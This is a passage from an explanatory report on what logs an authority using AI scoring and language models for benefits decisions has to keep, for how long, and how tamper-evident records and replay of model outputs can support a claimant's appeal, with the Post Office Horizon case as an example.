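People can have a low rejection rate even when they don't use a model. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the Los Angeles court rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The authority should also measure its officials' accuracy without the model, or it may blame the model for errors they would have made anyway.

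The easiest figure for the claimant to use may be the time her official spent. At 250 words a minute, he could have read about 17 words in four seconds, which is not enough to read the summary, let alone check the wages on page 4.

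## Deciding what the log must record

The authority can know that the official spent four seconds on the claimant's file only if its software recorded when he opened the file and when he agreed. Somebody had to plan for that before the case arose, because lost details are hard to recover after officials forget, suppliers replace their models and databases change. However, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

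A practical way to choose the fields is to imagine a tribunal hearing the claimant's case three years after her payments stopped. Nobody will remember the details by then, so the log has to contain the answers to the tribunal's questions. The tribunal may ask what the authority knew about her, where that information came from, which models processed it, and with which settings. It may also ask for the language model's input and output, what the official saw and did, and what the authority then told her.

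### A full record for the claimant

The entries below are invented, like the rest of her case. "System instructions" are the standing orders the authority's software adds before every file. "Tool calls" are the language model's requests to other software, such as a request to search a register.

| Field | Entry in the claimant's record | What the tribunal can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and run | Claim 48213, run 1 of 1, 2 March 2026, 09:14 | Whether the authority ran the models several times and kept one result |
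| Input data | Income mismatch of €650 a month, 3 late reports, 1 change of address | Whether the figures are right |
| Source of each input | Her form of 5 January (€600), tax office data of 27 February (€1,250), the authority's own registers | Where a wrong figure came from |
| Scoring model | Version 4.2, in use since 1 October 2025 | Which validation study applies |
| Score and threshold | 0.73 against 0.70, with the name of the manager who set the threshold | How close she was, and who has to justify the threshold |
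| Language model | The supplier's exact version name, randomness setting and length limit | Whether an expert is testing the same system |
| System instructions | Full text of version 11 | Whether the authority steered the model towards stopping payments |
| Prompt | Full text, with the score of 0.73 at the top | Whether the model saw the score |
| Retrieved documents | Pages 1 to 10 of 14, as they stood that morning | What the model did not receive |
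| Tool calls | One search of the wage register, with the search terms and the full reply | Whether the search could have found somebody else |
| Raw output | The whole recommendation, and any reasoning text the supplier returned | Whether other software altered the text before the official saw it |
| Screen shown to the official | Summary and recommendation, with links to pages 4 and 9 | What he could have checked |
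| Reviewer | Staff number 3071, last trained in May 2025, with power to reject | Whether he was competent and free to disagree |
| Time and pages | Opened at 10:41:07, agreed at 10:41:11, no pages opened | Whether he could have read the evidence |
| Changes and reasons | No changes, reasons box empty | What he added to the recommendation |
| Notice | The letter of 3 March, exactly as sent | Whether the stated reasons match the record |
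| Explanation given later | SHAP values of 14 April, with settings and reference group | Whether the authority chose its method after she appealed |
| Deletion date | 31 December 2032, suspended on 20 March because she appealed | Whether anything is missing, and why |

Several of these entries record something that did not happen. The model did not receive pages 11 to 14, and the official did not open page 4. If page 12 is a letter from a hospital, neither the model nor the official took it into account. Engineers have to plan such entries, because software normally writes to a log only when something happens. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), counts an expected change that does not occur as an event.

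The authority should save the full reply to each tool call, because the register may change by the next day. If the model searched by name alone and the register returned records for two women, the log would support the claimant's argument that the wages belong to someone else, which it could not do if it recorded only "wage register consulted".

Review time is only partial evidence of whether an official considered the case. An official who spends four seconds on a file did not read the cited pages in that session, but he might have read a paper copy the day before. A ten-minute review might include a phone call. The list of pages he opened helps, and so would a sentence in his own words explaining why he accepted or rejected the recommendation. He may not give his real motive, but he will have written the sentence before anyone appeals. If the same sentence appears in four hundred files,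 the claimant's lawyer can infer that he did not consider each case individually.

The most detailed official list is in a non-binding guide to record-keeping from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025). It sets out 19 kinds of information that a log commonly contains, including the model version and its settings, the input data and their source, the output, and the time of each action. In the guide's example of a system for promoting employees, the log also records the justification for each decision. The general list has no separate item for a language model's instructions or for the letter sent to the person affected, so an authority that copied it could leave both out of its log.

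The record of one case must also link to records about the model itself. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends that engineers track their training experiments and give every dataset an identifier, so that they can trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data. The claimant's lawyer may suspect that version 4.2 learned from biased investigations. The version number in her log will help her check this only if the supplier can still identify the past claims used to train that version.

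### The logs in the Post Office case

The clearest documented example of a log with the wrong fields involves ordinary accounting software. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants, most of whom had run British post office branches as subpostmasters, sued over shortfalls that the Horizon computer system showed in their accounts. The Post Office had demanded the money from many of them and prosecuted some. One disputed question was whether staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had long denied this, but in December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could.

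The logs of Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts should have shown how often this had happened and in which branches. But until July 2015 they recorded only when these users logged on and off, not what they did in between. In the older version of Horizon, some transactions that Fujitsu inserted looked as though the branch had made them. A subpostmaster who said she had not made an entry therefore had no reliable record to support her.

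Missing fields don't explain the whole scandal. Horizon also kept detailed transaction data, which the Post Office often did not obtain from Fujitsu before holding a subpostmaster responsible. But a benefits authority could easily reproduce the gap in the access logs. If it records only that official 3071 logged on at nine and approved 200 recommendations by noon, it can't show what he looked at.

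### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires much less than the claimant's full record. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change the July 2026 amendments made, and shows none in the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). For these articles, the amendments changed only the starting date, which is now December 2027 for systems like the claimant's.

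Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or may have changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article does not list the fields a benefits system must log, and it does not mention appeals. A lawyer could reasonably argue that wrongly stopping someone's benefits endangers her fundamental rights, so the log must at least make such cases identifiable. Even under that reading, engineers would not know whether to save the prompt.

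Remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces, is the only use with a minimum list. The log must include:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

This would still leave a defendant without some of the evidence he needs. The list omits the software version and the threshold, although error rates depend strongly on both, as the British tests show. It also requires input data to be logged only when the search finds a match. If the police tried nine pictures without success before a tenth matched him, his lawyer would want to know about the first nine. AESIA's example of workplace face recognition goes further and adds the confidence of each identification, details of the camera and any software updates.

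Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Three years after the claimant lost her benefits, a regulator could therefore still obtain the description of the scoring model, but the logs from her case might have been lawfully deleted.

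### Six months compared with real deadlines

Six months is too short for most of the disputes in which somebody would need the log.

| Situation | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| AI Act minimum for keeping logs | 6 months |
| British benefits: asking the department to reconsider, then appealing | 1 month for each step; for a late request to reconsider, up to 13 months from the decision |
| German benefits: reopening a decision after the one-month objection period | Back payments for up to 4 years, or 1 year for basic income support |
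| American consumer credit: records a lender must keep after its decision | 25 months |
| American consumer credit: suing a lender under ECOA | 5 years |
| English law: most claims for negligence or breach of contract | 6 years |

Even if a claimant meets every deadline, the log could be deleted before a tribunal hears her appeal. A claimant in Britain might ask for reconsideration after a month, wait four months for the department's answer, and take another month to prepare her appeal. The tribunal would then receive it six months after the decision, just as the minimum period for keeping the log ends. AESIA advises keeping records involved in a legal process until someone authorises their deletion, and an authority should apply that rule from the first request for reconsideration. But this cannot help a claimant who only finds out a year after the decision that a model had scored her.

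Her lawyer has a decent argument under Article 26(6) that the logs should be kept for more than six months. The article requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and sets six months only as the minimum. This system is meant to help make decisions that people may challenge, so a period that ends before they can finish challenging them does not seem appropriate. The authority could reply that the phrase refers to the technical purpose the provider declared, and no court has yet settled the point.

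People sometimes ask for old logs. In 2014 a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who also worked there, learned that colleagues had looked at his data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Every person has the right to know* (2023) says they did so in November and December 2013. SCL's *CJEU says individuals have the right to know when and why* (2023) dates his request for information to 29 May 2018, more than four years after they looked. The court decided that he was entitled to know when and for what purposes they had consulted his data. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains, the judgment treats log data about such consultations as personal data that people may ask to see. Under a six-month rule, the bank might have deleted the logs before he asked.

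The case note *ECJ 22 June 2023, case C-579/21 (Pankki S), Privacy* reports that this right does not in principle extend to the names of the employees. The authority can therefore identify its reviewer in the log by staff number and keep the list of names separately. A tribunal can still order it to identify the official.

The claimant's authority could sensibly keep the record until the final ordinary deadline for a claim, plus a few months because a court may take time to notify the other side. In England that would be a little over six years.

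### The two unfinished standards

Engineers will look to technical standards for the details that the AI Act leaves out. Two standards are forthcoming, but neither determines which fields the claimant's record should contain.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies finished voting on a draft in February 2026, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), DIN, Germany's standards body, still lists its version as a project. The project's title dates the international standard to 2026, but that does not show that it has been published, so a lawyer should check its status before relying on it.

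Under the draft, a log entry can contain a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a severity level. Developers choose which events to log according to risk and must justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The claimant's lawyer can ask for that justification and find out what the supplier decided to leave out. ISO/IEC mentions "user redress" only as one example of a possible aim of logging.

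*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes the information that the draft requires. Much of it concerns faults, such as error codes, failed operations, repeated attempts and recovery steps, which are useful for finding out why a system crashed. In the claimant's case, both models ran normally, the official clicked a button and the software sent a letter, so an error log would be empty for the day her payments stopped. The draft also covers user requests and human interventions, so a supplier could use it to build a good record of her case, but it does not impose a fixed format.

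The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and ties it to the AI Act. Its public enquiry began on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in May 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for a competent authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition leaves out the person affected, so a scoring model could pass the check even if it had scored the claimant on another woman's wages.

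The draft has a stricter rule for irreversible harm, which requires the provider to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The authority may say that lost benefits are reversible, since it can pay them back. Her lawyer could reply that it cannot give back a home she lost because she couldn't pay the rent. This question is worth debating while the supplier is designing the log, because once the record is gone, the answer will only determine who was at fault for losing it.

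### Full copies, fingerprints and personal data

The authority could log a document's fingerprint instead of a full copy. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the document's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. If the authority later produces page 4, the tribunal can use the fingerprint to check whether the model read that version. But nobody can reconstruct page 4 from its fingerprint, so the tribunal learns very little if the page has disappeared.

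ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard on audit trails for health records, keeps identifiers and links in the audit record and leaves the medical content in the patient's file. This works well as long as the file outlasts the log. A benefits authority could do the same with the scanned pages of a claim, if its filing system keeps old versions and nobody can delete them before the log expires. It should save full copies of anything that exists nowhere else, including the assembled prompt, the model's output and the replies from registers.

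Fingerprints do not necessarily protect privacy either. If the log contained only a fingerprint of the claimant's income mismatch, anyone who knew the method could calculate the fingerprint of every whole-euro amount up to €5,000 and see which one matched.

The GDPR complicates a policy of keeping everything, because an authority may hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The claimant's prompt might mention her health, her debts and her children's names, and a thief who copied the log would get such details about thousands of people. The GDPR does, however, let an authority refuse to erase data that are necessary for legal claims. An authority has good reason to keep a defined record until a known deadline for appeals or damages, but the chance that someone might sue one day is a weak reason to keep everything forever.

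The authority could also vary how much it keeps according to the outcome of the case. It needs the full record wherever it stopped or reduced a payment. Where payments continued, it could delete the prompt, the documents and the name fairly soon and keep only the inputs, score, versions and outcome. It should not delete these cases entirely, since an expert checking whether the model is unfair to people leaving temporary housing has to compare them with people whose payments continued. Removing the name may not be enough to make the rest anonymous, so the authority might have to round the amounts too.

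Under Article 18 of the GDPR, the claimant can ask the authority not to delete data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. Her lawyer should send this request in the first week and list the fields by name. If the request says only "all data relating to my client", the authority may send her form and the letter and let the prompt be deleted.

Courts in many countries let a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and the authority may fear that a complete log will expose them. The official's routine use of the language model is not legal advice, and copying a lawyer into the system does not make it so. If one of the authority's lawyers later uses the same model to prepare for the appeal, that session belongs in a separate, restricted log. The main log should still record when the session took place and who used the model, so that a judge can decide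 whether the claim to confidentiality is justified. The problem is harder if the model reads a lawyer's memo while searching the file to make a recommendation. Keeping such memos out of the model's reach is better than arguing about their confidentiality afterwards.

### When the supplier holds part of the record

Many authorities will use a language model that runs on its supplier's computers. The authority can itself record everything it sends and receives, but it may not see instructions that the supplier adds, filters that block or rewrite an answer, or the full reasoning text. It also may not know that the supplier has replaced the model if the name in the menu stays the same.

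The AI Act's duties to keep logs apply to each party only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The benefits authority can truthfully say that it never had the hidden instructions, and the company that sold it the system may say the same if it rents the language model from a third firm. Article 25(4) is supposed to prevent this by requiring the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

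That agreement protects the provider more than the authority, so the authority should put its own conditions in the purchase contract. These should require the provider to give an exact version name with every answer, announce changes in advance, and store the hidden parts for as long as the authority keeps its own log. The price of retrieving the hidden parts also matters. Under its contract with Fujitsu, the Post Office had to pay extra for audit data requests above a yearly limit, which gave it a reason not to make them.

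### Agents that take hundreds of steps

Suppose the authority replaces its language model with an agent that searches registers, writes to employers and drafts the letter to the claimant. It might take 300 steps on one file. At each step the model typically receives the whole history again, so a log that saves every prompt in full grows very quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts add up to

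1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) = 45,150,000 tokens.

The same history contains only 300,000 tokens of unique text. The authority can save each new piece of text once and record which pieces the model received at each step. The log is then about 150 times smaller, and an expert can still rebuild any prompt exactly.

Some agents summarize their own history when it gets too long, and from then on they work from the summary. The log has to keep both the full history and the summary. If the hospital letter appeared at step 40 and the summary at step 120 left it out, the omission explains why the agent did not use the letter at step 290.

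A tribunal is unlikely to read a log of 300 steps, so the software should mark the steps that changed something outside the agent, such as a letter it sent or an entry it altered in the claimant's file, and link each one to the steps it relied on. The judge can then start with the letter and work backwards. ISO/IEC requires links between log entries where they are feasible and necessary to manage risk. The authority could also have another model summarise the steps, but somebody would have to check the summary against the log.

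### Storage for 10,000 cases

Storage is so cheap that cost is a poor reason to keep an incomplete log. If the claimant's file has 14 pages of 500 words each, its text takes up about 42 kilobytes, and the rest of her record brings the total to roughly 100 kilobytes. This estimate uses 300 kilobytes for a scanned page and about four bytes for a token.

| What the authority keeps | One case | 10,000 cases |
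|---|---|---|
| The full record as text | 100 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte |
| Scans of all 14 pages | 4.2 megabytes | 42 gigabytes |
| An agent's 300 steps, each new piece of text once | 1.2 megabytes | 12 gigabytes |
| The same steps with the full prompt every time | 181 megabytes | 1.8 terabytes |

At a typical cloud storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, the text and scans for 10,000 cases would cost about 86 cents a month, or $62 over six years. Backups and security would multiply that several times, and staff who have to find a record and black out other people's names will cost far more than the storage. Even so, an authority that deleted the claimant's prompt after six months to free up space saved only a small fraction of a cent.

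## Proving the record intact and running the decision again

A log helps the claimant only if the tribunal can trust it, and the organisation that keeps it is usually her opponent. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases were in the same position. The Post Office treated the shortfalls Horizon reported as proof that money was missing, and prosecutors used them as evidence of theft or false accounting.

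Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon, but the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Earlier that year, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu had discussed an error that gave about 40 branches wrong balances. Their meeting notes included a warning that the error could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data, but Misra's lawyers did not get those notes. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for it had not disclosed errors he knew about. The people it had convicted learned of this advice only in 2020. They also had not been told that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely.

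In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, but left out the cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support.

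### The presumption that computers work properly

English criminal law made it harder for defendants like Misra to challenge Horizon. Under a 1984 statute, anyone relying on a computer-generated document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden shifts back to the party relying on it. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system.

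Even Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who wants the law changed, accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation. Prosecutors use computer evidence in huge numbers of driving cases, and few of those defendants have reason to doubt the machine. The government has therefore suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. Text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts would stay under the present rule. If the benefits authority prosecuted the claimant for fraud, her score of 0.73 would probably count as generated evidence.

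Reform has moved slowly. The government's consultation closed in April 2025. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption and let courts assess the reliability of computer evidence whenever someone reasonably challenged it. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also cited a letter in which she said that France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests first. The amendment's sponsor then withdrew it.

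The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, listed "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer" in its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). The item concerned compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, a smaller step than abolishing the presumption. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and left the part on hearsay unchanged. The committee may also lack the power to do much more. Its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its agreement that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law. The presumption, which still applies, is also a matter of common law.

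### A hash chain over three entries

An authority can make its records easier to trust by keeping a tamper-evident log, in which later changes can be detected. Such a log is built on a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character code that serves as its fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

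hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two texts. Suppose the authority wants to hide the fact that its official spent four seconds on the claimant's file, so it changes the opening time from 10:41:07 to 10:31:07. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official 3071 opened the file at 10:41:07 | 8c1f | b36e |
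| 2. Official 3071 agreed at 10:41:11 | 2ad7 | 71c0 |
| 3. The software sent the letter on 3 March | e950 | 4f12 |

If the authority changes only the time, anyone can recalculate the first code and see that it no longer matches. If it also replaces the first code, the second stops matching, and correcting the second causes a mismatch in the third. To hide the change, the authority has to recalculate the whole chain, which then ends in 4f12 instead of e950.

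*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that anyone who produced two different logs with the same final code would have found a collision, meaning two different texts with the same hash. Nobody has publicly found one for SHA-256. But this protects the claimant only if someone outside the authority has kept the original code, because a fully recalculated chain looks normal. The authority could print the latest code, 2ad7, on its letter to the claimant. She would then have evidence of what the first two entries contained, even if she didn't know what the code was for.

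### Ten hashes for one record among 1,024

To check a hash chain, an expert needs every entry up to the hash she trusts, and most of those entries concern other people. With a Merkle tree, she doesn't need them. Suppose the authority has 1,024 records from one day. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, is left after ten rounds.

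To prove that the claimant's record is among the 1,024, the authority gives her expert the record and ten hashes. The expert hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the ten, which is the neighbouring record's hash, and hashes the pair. The expert then repeats the joining and hashing with each remaining hash in order. If the final result matches the published root, the record was in the tree. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and a tree of about a million records would need only 20 hashes. Because people can guess short entries from their hashes, the software should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

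The authority then digitally signs the root with a private key, which only the authority should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The expert should get the public key from an independent source, because a forger can supply a false key along with a false signature.

A signature does not prove when the authority signed, because the authority controls its own clock. The authority can therefore send the root to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the records. The timestamp proves that the root existed by that time, but not that the official agreed at 10:41. If the authority obtains a timestamp only at midnight, it has more than 13 hours to change that entry unnoticed. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, acknowledges the same gap in the design of a logging system for AI agents, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

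### What tamper-evident logging costs

Recent systems combine these techniques with little overhead. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) logged simulated actions of AI agents with a hash chain and a Merkle tree for every 100 entries. They also published each tree's root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. Each entry used 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log.

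A log of 10,000 entries was then tampered with at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those to the last entry, because no later entry exists to expose a change. Adding the Merkle trees caught these too. Only the published roots exposed an operator who kept two complete versions of the log, because each version was consistent by itself. An authority could use two such versions to show one history to the regulator and another to the claimant.

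At the prices they assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not already agreed on someone they both trust. A benefits authority in the EU probably doesn't need one, because EU law already gives special weight to timestamps from approved services.

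The software must also not report a record as saved before it is on disk. Programs usually hand data to the operating system, which may keep it in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails in between, the payment may already have stopped, but the record of why will be lost. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a logging program that returns a signed receipt for each record, stating whether the program waited for the record to be written to disk.

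| What the software does before it continues | Median time per record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plain log entry | 0.02 milliseconds | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Adds the hash chain and Merkle trees | 0.05 milliseconds | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Signs a receipt without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | Beshane |
| Waits for the disk, then signs a receipt | 16 milliseconds | Beshane |

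Waiting for the disk took over 100 times as long and limited the program to about 240 records a second. That might be too slow for a bank that approves card payments, but the benefits authority could record 10,000 claims in about 42 seconds, so it has no good reason not to wait. It could also send the claimant her receipt, so that she could prove the matching record had existed if the authority later failed to produce it. An authority buying such software should test it, because Beshane admits that the released program did not reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper on the same project.

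### What an intact log does not prove

A tamper-evident log can show that an entry has not been changed since it was recorded, but not that the entry was correct. If Horizon had calculated a wrong balance and then hashed, signed and timestamped it, the Post Office could have proved only that nobody had altered the balance afterwards. Such a log would have helped more with remote access if it had recorded every change by Fujitsu's staff with the name of the person who made it. The subpostmasters could then have seen who had made the disputed entries.

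The log also can't prove that it is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace. If the authority ran the language model three times and logged only the run that recommended stopping payment, every hash in the log would still match. Beshane's program numbers each record and won't open a log with a missing number, but a run that didn't reach the program has no number. Racioppi's design makes every request from an AI agent pass through the logging software, because the other systems accept no connections from anywhere else. This is a good principle, but the system is still under construction and he reports no measurements.

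Hashes cannot restore lost data, so the authority still needs backups, preferably with some outside its control. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that a fault in the English court service's software caused evidence to be lost or overwritten.

### Certified records in the United States and qualified timestamps in the EU

Two Federal Rules of Evidence, both in effect since December 2017, let a party in an American federal court authenticate an electronic record without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that data are a true copy of what was on a device or in a file, usually by comparing hashes. The party must give the other side reasonable written notice before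 the trial or hearing, and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

If the claimant's case were in such a court, the authority's technician might use Rule 902(14) to certify that the log on a memory stick has the same hash as the log on the server. Matching hashes don't show that the server's log was true. A certificate under Rule 902(13) has to describe a system that produces accurate results, but the committee that drafted both rules explained that a certificate establishes only authenticity. The claimant could still object that the record is hearsay or irrelevant, argue that it is wrong, or challenge the certificate itself. A Fujitsu engineer could have signed a certificate for Horizon, so her lawyer should ask what the person certifying knows about the system's past errors.

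The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, gives more weight to a qualified timestamp, meaning one from a provider that a national authority has approved and supervises. Courts must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it have not changed since. The claimant would have to disprove this, and would struggle to do so unless the provider had made a mistake. A court may not reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it gets no presumption. Since 2024 the regulation has also recognised qualified electronic ledgers, and courts must presume that their records are intact and in the right order.

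These presumptions cover the data only from the moment of the timestamp, so they would also protect a false opening time if the authority had entered it before midnight.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

An intact log also allows replay, which is running the same model again on the logged input to check that it gives the same output. This is easy for the scoring model. The expert enters the three logged figures into version 4.2 and should get 0.73. If she gets 0.61, either the log is wrong or the authority has given her a different model.

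A language model is harder to replay. It normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, so its answers vary. Software can repeat the same random choices if the log contains the seed, the number used to start the random number generator. Users can also switch off random sampling so that the program always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not.

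The difference between runs starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions for every token.

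The order of addition changes because a supplier's server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the software may split the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Usually this affects only distant decimal places. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. The recommendation about the claimant can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at 09:15.

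In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured this effect. With random sampling switched off, they asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but in a benefits case the answers could split in the same way between "stop" and "continue".

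They fixed this by rewriting the parts of the software that depended on batch size so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, their first version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version. A slowdown of this size would be acceptable for a recommendation that an official should spend several minutes checking. The authority would still have to record the hardware and software versions, because other chips may add in a different order.

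Agents are much harder to replay from start to finish. If each of an agent's 300 steps has a 99% chance of coming out the same, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The expert should replay one step at a time, giving the model the logged history up to that point and using the logged replies from registers instead of searching them again.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

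A decision can be run again only if the model is still available. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it from its developer service 16 months later, in October 2025. If the authority used a similar service in March 2026 and the tribunal heard the case three years later, the model would probably no longer be available.

A supplier can withdraw a model from service without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with few exceptions. This helps a court that can order the company to run an old model, but it gives the claimant no right to use one. A purchase contract could require the supplier to keep the model available to run for as long as the authority keeps its logs.

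Alternatively, an independent third party could hold a frozen copy of the model. Companies already deposit source code with escrow agents, who release it if the supplier goes bankrupt, and a contract could name a tribunal's order as another reason for release. The deposit should include the parameters, the program that runs them, the software that turns text into tokens, the settings, and a few test prompts with their expected answers. The holder should run those tests when the copy arrives, because otherwise nobody may notice a missing file until the hearing. The log should contain the hash of the deposited files so the expert can check that she has the right model.

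An authority can afford to store even a very large model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte each, the file would be 1.4 terabytes. Storing it for six years at a cloud price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month would cost about $2,000. Renting hardware powerful enough to run it costs more, but the authority pays for that only when somebody asks for a replay. Anyone may download and keep an open model, so an authority that chooses one can make its own copy without the supplier's help.

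Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show how to keep a model unchanged while it is in use. Their program, which looks for cyberattacks in network records, has one mode for training and certifying models and another for real cases. In the second mode, it checks the model's hash and blocks retraining, so investigators can document that they used exactly the model that was certified.

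### Reporting 100 reruns

If the authority used a service without batch-independent software, an exact replay may fail even if nobody did anything wrong. The expert should then run the logged prompt many times, say 100, with the original version and settings, and report how often each recommendation appears. She can ignore differences in wording, but someone who doesn't know the logged result should decide which outputs count as recommendations to stop payment.

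Suppose 90 of the 100 reruns recommend stopping the claimant's payments (95% confidence interval for the true rate: about 82% to 95%). The logged recommendation is therefore typical of the system, and the log is believable on this point. But the system would have recommended something else in roughly one run in ten. If only 55 of the 100 reruns had recommended stopping payments, the claimant could argue that chance had largely decided which recommendation the official read, and that the official needed a better reason to agree with it.

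If none of the 100 reruns recommends stopping payment, the model probably does so in less than 3% of runs. The original recommendation could still have been an unlucky run, but the tribunal should first ask whether the supplier changed the model under the same name or added hidden instructions, or whether someone edited the prompt in the log.

The parties should agree on the number of reruns in advance, and the expert should report all of them. Even if the model recommended stopping payment in only 3% of runs, an authority that reran it 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting that result at least once. Showing the tribunal only that run would be misleading.

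### Cryptographic proofs of which model ran

A supplier that refuses to let anyone else run its model can still offer a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. When the model produces an output, the supplier's software translates the calculation into a large set of equations and generates a proof that they all hold for the committed parameters and the stated input. The expert can check the proof quickly without seeing the parameters. A supplier that used a different model would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

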